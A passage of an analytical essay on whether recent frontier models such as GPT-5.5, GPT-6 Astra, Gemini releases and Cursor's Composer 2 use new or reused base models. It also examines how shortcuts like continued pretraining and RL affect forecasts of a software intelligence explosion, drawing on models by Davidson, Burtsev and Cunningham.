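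The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* makes a stronger claim in its title than Brockman did, and doesn't attribute it to OpenAI. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so if the claim is right, OpenAI went almost fourteen months between releases of new base models. During that time it released GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4.

Some outside observers also believe that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 share one base, but this is a weak inference, and others dispute it for GPT-5.2. The knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end, is September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and August 2025 for the next three models. GPT-5.2 also cost 40% more per token than GPT-5.1. A new, larger base could explain both changes. But OpenAI could have moved the cutoff by adding newer data in mid-training, and it can charge more for a better model of the same size.

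This disagreement greatly affects the estimate for OpenAI. If GPT-5.2 was a new base model, GPT-5.5 came about four months after the previous base model, rather than fourteen.

There is less evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a new base model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether it was a new pretrain. Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details or architecture, but said it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described it as its largest training run so far. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and "big bets" across pretraining, RL and alignment.

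A new base model seems the most likely explanation. Astra came out about four months after GPT-5.5, which is enough time for a run on this scale. At the speed Meta's GPUs reached on Llama 3.1 405B, 100,000 of them could in theory repeat that model's pretraining in 11 days. But continuing to pretrain GPT-5.5's base on a very large scale, as Moonshot did with K2, would also fit what OpenAI has disclosed, and so would a large RL run, since "training run" can mean either.

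Release dates are also only a rough guide to when a developer trained a model. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, but OpenAI didn't launch it until March 2023. Axios reports that OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra to add safety testing. Two base models released four months apart could have finished training much closer together or further apart.

### Google and Anthropic

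Google's model cards, short documents describing each model, include a line on any earlier model that the new one depends on. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". This is about as clear as developers' statements get, but it rules out only the reuse of old weights. Google could still have used older models as teachers, since a student model can start from random weights.

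The evidence for Google's later models is mostly indirect. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published three months later, describes that model as "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series", which suggests that it uses the same base model. However, Google DeepMind (2026) explicitly names Gemini 3.5 Flash as the parent of a specialised model, Gemini Robotics-ER 2.

The dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* show how many releases can fit between two main generations. The card for Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025 and the one for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026. Eight other Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite models came in between, not counting image, audio and Omni versions. Gemini 3.7 Flash followed 3.6 Flash by 23 days, and 3.8 Flash followed 20 days later. (Some of these dates may be for updates to the cards, so the gaps are approximate.)

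Three weeks is too short for Google to have learned from one of these Flash models and then pretrained the next from scratch. It could have pretrained several at once, but further training of a shared base is a simpler explanation. The new version number suggests that Gemini 4 Argon has a new base, though a product name is weak evidence. Version numbers also don't show whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 share a base.

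| Model | Relation to earlier bases | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | Continue V3's base | Stated by DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek-V4 | New base | Inferred from its published size |
| Kimi K2.5 | Continues K2's base, with about as much training again | Stated by Moonshot |
| Gemini 3 Pro | New base | Stated by Google |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Probably Gemini 3 Pro's base | Inferred from Google's description |
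| Gemini 4 Argon | Probably a new base | Inferred from its name |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | One shared base | Inferred, and disputed for GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | New base | Stated by Brockman |
| GPT-5.5 | First fully retrained base since GPT-4.5 | Reported by The Next Web |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably a new base | Inferred from the size of the run and OpenAI's description |

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

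OpenAI had good reason to put off another large pretraining run in 2025 because it could get more from post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than the one before it.

Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made it much more useful to increase post-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance.

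Suppose pretraining costs $200 million and post-training $2 million. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally good model for about a ninth of the total cost. Tripling post-training in the original budget would add $4 million, while tripling pretraining would add $400 million. These round numbers illustrate the ratio and are not an estimate of what OpenAI paid. The size of the saving also depends on the benchmark.

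OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. RL needs many experiments and a lot of good training problems, and a larger model takes longer to generate its attempts at those problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were doing better at coding, and customers had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, although OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

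These estimates come from an outside group and cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI points out that a model's training compute is hard to define if a larger model wrote some of its data. The same problem came up with distillation, where the result depends on whether you count the teacher's compute.

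Post-training can substitute for a new pretraining run with far less compute, but only while it's a small part of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it reaches 10% after four months and 100% after eight. From then on, another tenfold increase takes far more compute than a new pretraining run as large as the last.

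For this reason, Epoch AI expected the fast growth to last not much more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run fits that prediction, but doesn't show how OpenAI divided the compute between pretraining and RL.

### How much does a new base improve the scores?

If a new base matters a lot, you might expect scores to jump when a developer introduces one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, gives GPT-5 150.0, GPT-5.4 156.2 and GPT-5.5 158.6. The table compares the gain before the new base with the gain at its release:

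| Change | Gain | Days between releases | Gain per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (7 August 2025) to GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026) | 6.2 points | 210 | 0.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026) | 2.4 points | 49 | 1.5 points |

The index rose about 1.7 times as fast when OpenAI changed the base model. But the earlier releases account for 72% of the total gain, so OpenAI improved its models a great deal before it introduced the base that Brockman described.

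Neither figure isolates the effect of the base model. The most obvious problem is that GPT-5.2 may also have had a new base. If it did, the first row includes a change of base, and the table doesn't make the comparison it was meant to.

The rates also depend on release dates, which have little to do with how long the work took. GPT-5.5 came out 49 days after GPT-5.4, so OpenAI must have worked on the two models at the same time. If it had released GPT-5.5 a month later with no other change, the model's rate of gain would have fallen to 0.9 points, the same as before.

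Small errors in the scores also matter. If the scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were each off by up to half a point, the real gain could be from 1.4 to 3.4 points. At the lower end, progress with the new base would again be no faster.

Post-training differs between the models too. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI had been improving its post-training for several releases, while GPT-5.5 was the first release on a new base. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the first release would be an early version and that OpenAI would do much more of each later step. The 2.4-point gain may therefore understate what the base eventually made possible. But OpenAI could also have used its newest post-training methods on GPT-5.5, in which case some of the gain would not come from the base.

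Individual benchmarks are not much clearer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, up from 27.1% for GPT-5.4. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, it scored 58.6%, up only from 57.7%. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 needs significantly fewer tokens for the same coding tasks and generates each token as fast as GPT-5.4, improvements that an index based only on accuracy would not measure.

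To measure the effect of a base model properly, a developer would have to give an old base and a new one the same post-training and compare the results. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did something similar on a small scale while developing its Composer 2 model.

### Composer 2, built on someone else's base

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made a coding model without pretraining one from scratch. Cursor compared several existing base models on its own code, on coding knowledge and on the ability to keep track of changing information. It also considered how efficiently each would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters.

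Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining on a data mix of mostly code. Most of this training used sequences of 32,000 tokens. It was followed by a shorter stage with sequences of 256,000 tokens, then a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The model's loss on Cursor's internal code fell steadily during training.

The company also added layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model then only checks these predictions, which is faster than generating tokens one at a time. The company started the new layers from random weights and trained them by distillation to match the main model's probabilities. Composer 2 therefore combines continued pretraining with a small weight conversion and some distillation.

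#### Does a lower loss lead to better RL?

A lower loss on code doesn't guarantee a better coding agent, so Cursor tested the connection on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B:

1. Continue the model's pretraining with three different amounts of compute.
2. Fine-tune each of the three resulting checkpoints on the same small dataset and measure its loss.
3. Give each checkpoint an identical RL run.
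4. Compare the rewards after a fixed number of RL updates.

The checkpoints with lower loss earned higher rewards. Rush concludes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better base knowledge reliably leads to a better agent. The test was well designed because the RL was the same each time, but "reliably" is a strong word for a result from three checkpoints of one model. Because the number of RL updates was fixed, the test also can't show whether the weaker checkpoints would have caught up with more RL. The checkpoints with lower loss had used more compute, so the test doesn't show that continued pretraining was a better use of that compute than a longer RL run would have been.

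The result agrees with Runwal and colleagues' finding that training on selected data before RL improves the final model. Here the starting model was already specialized in code, and extra training on code still helped.

#### What RL added

For RL, Cursor had the model work on coding tasks in an environment that closely copied its own product, with the same tools for searching, editing and running code. The model attempted each task several times, and training favoured the better attempts. Cursor never trained the model on the same task twice, and it used more of the harder tasks later in the run.

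Cursor also used RL to train the model to summarize its progress on long tasks. The model continues from these summaries, so it can keep working after it has filled its context. The final reward applies to every token the model writes during the task, including the summaries, so it learns to write summaries that keep the important details.

A penalty for effort encourages it to finish easy tasks quickly:

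C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort deduct 2 points, as do the next 5 and the next 7. Extra work is therefore penalized less on a task that already needs a lot of it. None of this required training a new base model.

During Cursor's RL training, both the average score and the best-of-K score (the best result from K attempts at a task) rose throughout. If RL only made existing abilities more reliable, the average should rise while best-of-K stays about the same. Cursor takes this as evidence that RL also increased the range of problems the model can solve.

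That's a reasonable reading, but best-of-K can rise without any completely new ability. If a model's chance of solving a task goes from 1% to 10% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 8% to 57%, even though it could already solve the task occasionally. Cursor's result is good evidence that RL doesn't have to trade variety for consistency, but it doesn't settle whether RL can teach a model something its base could never do.

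#### How far it got

The table compares Composer 2 with its starting point and with two leading models from early 2026. Where the other models' developers reported different scores, those are given in brackets.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
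| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

The 25-point gain on CursorBench is the largest, but it is also the most favourable comparison, because Cursor built that test from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 in the same environment. The gain on Terminal-Bench, an outside test of command-line tasks, is 11 to 14 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests software problems in several programming languages, the gain is almost 9 points using Cursor's score for K2.5 but less than 1 using Moonshot's.

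Composer 2 still came close to the best closed models of the time on these tests, even though the company behind it didn't train its own base model. GPT-5.4 stayed ahead on all three, and a month later GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, according to OpenAI. The scores don't show how much of Composer 2's gain came from continued pretraining and how much from RL, because the table doesn't include a version trained with only one of them.

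Composer 2 also depended on pretraining that Moonshot had already done. By the 6ND rule, K2's original run and the continuation for K2.5 together took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Cursor didn't have to repeat this pretraining because Moonshot had published the weights.

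## How much do the shortcuts shorten the cycle of AI improving AI?

If AI systems take over AI research, better AI could do better research, which would produce still better AI. Some researchers expect this loop to speed up even with a fixed stock of chips, and call the result a software intelligence explosion. Software here means everything that improves a model apart from more computing power, such as algorithms and data. One objection is that an improvement can't help with research until a model has it, and training a model from random weights takes months. AI systems might find a year's worth of ideas in a week and then wait three months for the next model.

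How much the wait matters depends on how short fresh runs can become and how many improvements can skip them.

### Five doublings become six

The most direct analysis of the objection is Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson. He first estimates N, the number of times the efficiency of AI software must double before the pace of progress doubles. He puts N at about five once AI has fully automated AI research, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. With N = 5, if efficiency initially takes 60 days to double, it takes 30 days after five doublings.

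Davidson then adds a second step to the cycle, training a new model. To halve the length of the cycle, both steps have to take half as long. Five software doublings halve the research time. The developer can halve the training time by using one more doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The pace of progress therefore doubles every six software doublings instead of every five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

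In this model, if the pace of progress would otherwise double after N software doublings, retraining raises that number to N + 1. Retraining slows the acceleration but can't stop it, and the effect is larger in extreme scenarios. For example, if the pace would otherwise double with every software doubling, retraining makes it take two software doublings, which is twice as long.

Davidson also assumes that research and training alternate, although a developer can keep doing research while a model trains. This assumption biases his estimate of the delay upward.

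Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added the extra doubling to a larger simulation with randomly drawn parameters. They estimated the chances that an explosion would compress at least three years, or ten years, of AI progress into one. Including retraining changed these probabilities by no more than two percentage points. This is partly because progress slows down in about 40% of their cases, and retraining makes that slowdown more gradual. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how much retraining delays progress when progress accelerates.

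Their formula for N also gives a higher number than five at the paper's median values:

1/N = p × (1 − 1/r)

The parameter r measures the returns to software research, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. The parameter p measures how much extra parallel work helps. With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, N is 20, so one more doubling would make little difference.

### Five months become sixteen

Davidson's note also contains a spreadsheet model, which gives a much longer delay. It starts with an AI that can do all AI research and was trained for 100 days with 10²⁹ FLOP, about 2,600 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At that starting point, software is already improving about ten times as fast as when he wrote the note.

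In the version without retraining, every new algorithm immediately makes the existing AI more productive. In the other version, the developer uses half the computing power for research and half for more training. Better algorithms make the new training more effective, and the AI's productivity grows in proportion to its total effective training. Both versions start at a speed that would double software in 35 days if the AI's contribution stayed at its first-day level.

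The total rises slowly at first because the original 100 days of training count for so much. After 60 days, each new operation is worth four of the original ones, but the total has grown only 1.6-fold. It has grown 2.5-fold after 100 days and 13-fold after 200, according to the note's table. (The text gives 100-fold for day 200, which doesn't match.)

The table below shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite. This can happen in finite time because each doubling takes less time than the last (79% as long when N = 3, for example). Real software would reach some limit first.

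| N | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day initial run | Retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Under the first argument, an explosion at N = 3 would last about 30% longer, or six and a half months instead of five. The spreadsheet gives 16 months. They differ because they assume different lengths for a training run when the explosion begins. The first argument fits a gradual move to full automation, in which runs get shorter as progress speeds up, so they take about a tenth of their old length by the time software improves ten times as fast. The spreadsheet combines that tenfold pace with a 100-day run, which fits a sudden jump to full automation. Starting with a 30-day run reduces the delay.

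### The model with retraining has no fresh runs

The version "with retraining" adds new training to a running total, so the AI never loses what it gained from the original 100 days. This is much closer to continued pretraining than to training from scratch. So the 16 months is how long an explosion takes when every new algorithm works on the existing model but needs more training to have an effect. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil built a version in which each new model starts from scratch, but doesn't report its results.

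Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days and then finds algorithms that are four times as efficient. Training that model for another 100 days on the same chips would bring its total effective compute to five times the original (1 + 4), compared with four times for a fresh 100-day run. The final difference is modest, but the fresh run would need 25 days just to match the old model, while continued training would improve it from the first day.

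The old training also loses value as algorithms improve. If algorithms were 20 times as efficient, the total would be 21 for the run that builds on the old model and 20 for the run from scratch, which would match the old model in five days.

This assumes that new algorithms work as well on old weights as on new ones. If continued training gets only a twofold gain instead of fourfold, its total after 100 days is 1 + 2 = 3, and the fresh run overtakes it on day 50. Splitting a trained model into experts involves the same trade-off.

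### Can a run keep getting shorter?

Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't spread training across enough chips. That risk depends on how a more efficient algorithm saves compute. Llama 3.1 405B needed about a million updates over roughly 78 days, or about seven seconds each. An algorithm that needs a tenth as many updates would shorten the run to about eight days without any change to the cluster. If it instead needs a tenth of the arithmetic in each update, the cluster has to finish each update in 0.7 seconds to get the same speedup, and the time GPUs spend exchanging results may not shrink as much as the arithmetic.

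A tenfold reduction seems possible. A thousandfold reduction of the second kind would leave seven milliseconds per update, which is hard to believe for a large model spread over thousands of GPUs. The thousandfold case may not matter, because Davidson and Houlden don't expect progress to average 30 times its recent pace over a year without a major paradigm change.

Developers would also have to choose shorter runs. *The longest training run*, an analysis of Epoch AI's model, finds the best length by weighing the benefit of waiting for better hardware against the time left before a deadline. If hardware improves at a constant rate g, the best run lasts 1/g.

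The same reasoning works for software, if a run has to keep the algorithms it started with. When software doubles every month, as in Davidson's spreadsheet, g is ln 2, or 0.69 a month, and the best run lasts 1.4 months, or 44 days. A developer would therefore have good reason to stop using 100-day runs. But *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* finds that the lengths of past runs don't support this account of how researchers choose, although they fit most of the model's upper bounds, so the 44 days shouldn't be read as a forecast of what developers will do.

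A harder problem is that some algorithms work well only in large runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

If algorithm quality and training compute are both 8, capability is 64. Doubling algorithm quality to 16 adds nothing until compute also grows, and halving compute to shorten the run lowers capability to 16. The extra doubling in Davidson's argument would therefore save no time.

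This may be partly because of what developers have looked for. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers with growing compute have little reason to search for algorithms that work best in small runs. With compute fixed, AI researchers might find more of them. If they don't, progress could slow down instead of accelerating. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve r and lower Davidson and Houlden's median from 1.2 to 0.6.

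### How long an idea waits

Suppose a developer starts a training run from scratch every 18 months, and each run takes three months. If an idea is equally likely to turn up at any time, it waits an average of nine months for the next run to start and three more for it to finish, a total of 12 months. Suppose also that a portable idea, which the developer can add to an existing model, takes one month. The shortcut then saves an average of 11 months.

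If 70% of ideas are portable, the average wait is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.3 months. If 30% are portable, it's 8.7 months.

But some late additions may work less well than the same data or design would in a fresh run. Suppose a portable idea delivers a share k of its effect after one month and the rest with the next fresh run. If q is the share of ideas that are portable, the average wait, weighted by effect, is:

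W = 12 − 11 × q × k

| Share of the effect that comes early (k) | 70% of ideas portable | 30% of ideas portable |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4.3 months | 8.7 months |
| 80% | 5.8 months | 9.4 months |
| Half | 8.2 months | 10.4 months |

Only the product of q and k matters, so making 70% of ideas portable at half strength has the same effect as making 35% portable at full strength.

The run itself takes up only three of the 12 months' wait for a fresh run, so cutting it to one month would reduce the wait to 10 months. Without any shortcuts, starting a three-month run every six months would reduce the wait to six months, and starting each run as soon as the last had finished would reduce it to four and a half. Large developers have often kept the same base model for over a year, so the gap between runs probably causes more delay than the runs themselves. AI researchers could shorten that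 gap by preparing data and testing designs faster, provided there's enough compute for the tests.

Faster research also means that any remaining wait delays more new ideas. If AI made research ten times as fast, a 4.3-month wait would hold up about three and a half years of work at the old pace.

### A smaller gain, sooner

An average wait treats ideas as separate, but in a feedback loop each gain helps to produce the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease:

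R = χ × a / σ

The parameter a measures how much research productivity rises as AI improves, χ is the share of that gain that reaches the successor model, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later cycles if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1.

Burtsev also includes a fixed delay, τ, before an improvement raises research productivity. However fast the research itself becomes, the gain can't grow at a rate above:

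ln(R) / τ

This is less optimistic than Davidson's first argument, in which the delay shrinks as progress speeds up. With R = 2 and a 12-month wait, a gain can double at most once a year. A shortcut that takes one month and keeps the full effect would let it double every month.

If the shortcut keeps 80% of the effect, R falls to 1.6 and the gain can still double about every six weeks. But if it keeps half, R falls to 1 and the gain doesn't grow, however quickly the developer adds it. The waiting-time table doesn't show this, because in it, getting half the effect early is always better than getting nothing early. A developer who uses both routes would get part of the gain early and the rest later, so the real result would fall between these cases.

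Nobody has measured χ, a or σ. Burtsev's scenarios use a half-year delay, which he chose as plausible, and he doesn't present them as forecasts.

### New techniques without textbooks

A new model may also need to learn about the techniques used to build it. Current models understand the Transformer, the standard design for language models, partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. Forethought's 2026 post calls the resulting loss of ability a paradigm tax. An AI might match human researchers on the techniques it learned from people but fall behind them on those it invented.

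A developer could teach an existing model about a new technique without a fresh training run by using synthetic continued pretraining on a large collection of explanations, code and worked problems. As with a company's private documents, adding just a few AI-written papers to the training data wouldn't be enough. Even the larger collection wouldn't build the technique into the model, though, and generating it uses compute that could have gone to research.

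The author also expects better data to become harder to make once AI passes the best human experts, because there will be no better human work to copy. But the post argues that both problems would affect each later generation about equally, so progress would still accelerate. If every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. The author would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

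The argument about acceleration is reasonable, but it isn't based on any experiment. The tax might also discourage developers from trying unfamiliar designs, because a model would be better at improving familiar ones. Weight conversion has a similar bias.

### Is the loop strong enough?

A short delay matters much less if the loop isn't strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to increase research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers.

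The researchers then compare the threshold with recent experience. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers think the fourfold figure is too high, but even if it's right, productivity rose by about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4. That average is below the threshold, though the current gain per point could be higher, and the researchers think it has been rising.

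Two of the people who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The paper's model has no retraining delay. In Burtsev's model, the delay affects how fast gains grow but not whether R is above 1, so a shortcut can't make a fading loop self-sustaining just by being faster. It would also have to carry over more of each gain or make research more productive.

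A delay of several months would also matter much less in an acceleration that takes years than in a five-month explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere. In that simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years.

### Why shortcuts might remove most of the delay

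A model doesn't have to be better at everything to help improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Mid-training and RL have made existing base models, such as the one behind Cursor's Composer 2, much better at tasks such as writing code, running experiments and checking results.

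Some improvements don't need any training. If a new method halves the compute needed to run a model, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Better prompts and tools can also help immediately. Davidson's model of retraining leaves out these gains and those from post-training, and he says they could allow a very fast intelligence explosion without retraining from scratch.

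A developer could also keep improving its current model for research while a successor trains from scratch, then apply the same post-training methods to the new base model. On this view, the 12-month wait applies only to the few ideas that need a new base model, and the AI researchers can work on other ideas in the meantime.

### Why they might not

Shortcuts speed up the use of an idea that is known to work, but someone has to find that out first. If the idea's advantage appears only in a large training run from scratch, the developer has to do that run, even if a shortcut could add the idea quickly afterwards. A developer who relied on small tests would reject some of the best ideas and accept others that fail at full size.

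Running more copies of the current model may not make up for the lack of a better one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

Portable improvements could also run into the parts of the system they can't change. Cunningham and colleagues show this with two algorithms whose compute costs add up:

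1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the parts that a developer can improve on an existing model and the parts that need a fresh training run each start out accounting for half the cost. Making the first group ten times as efficient would raise overall efficiency only 1.8-fold, and even an infinite improvement would only double it. The result would be what the researchers call a growth spurt, which ends when the parts that need a fresh run account for nearly all the cost.

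Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently or getting better results from them, and less with designing architectures. Many improvements of the first kind are portable, meaning existing models can use them. If they're right, shortcuts would probably remove most of the delay early on, when AI is finding portable improvements. The wait for training runs from scratch would matter more later, as those improvements ran out and more of the remaining progress depended on new designs.
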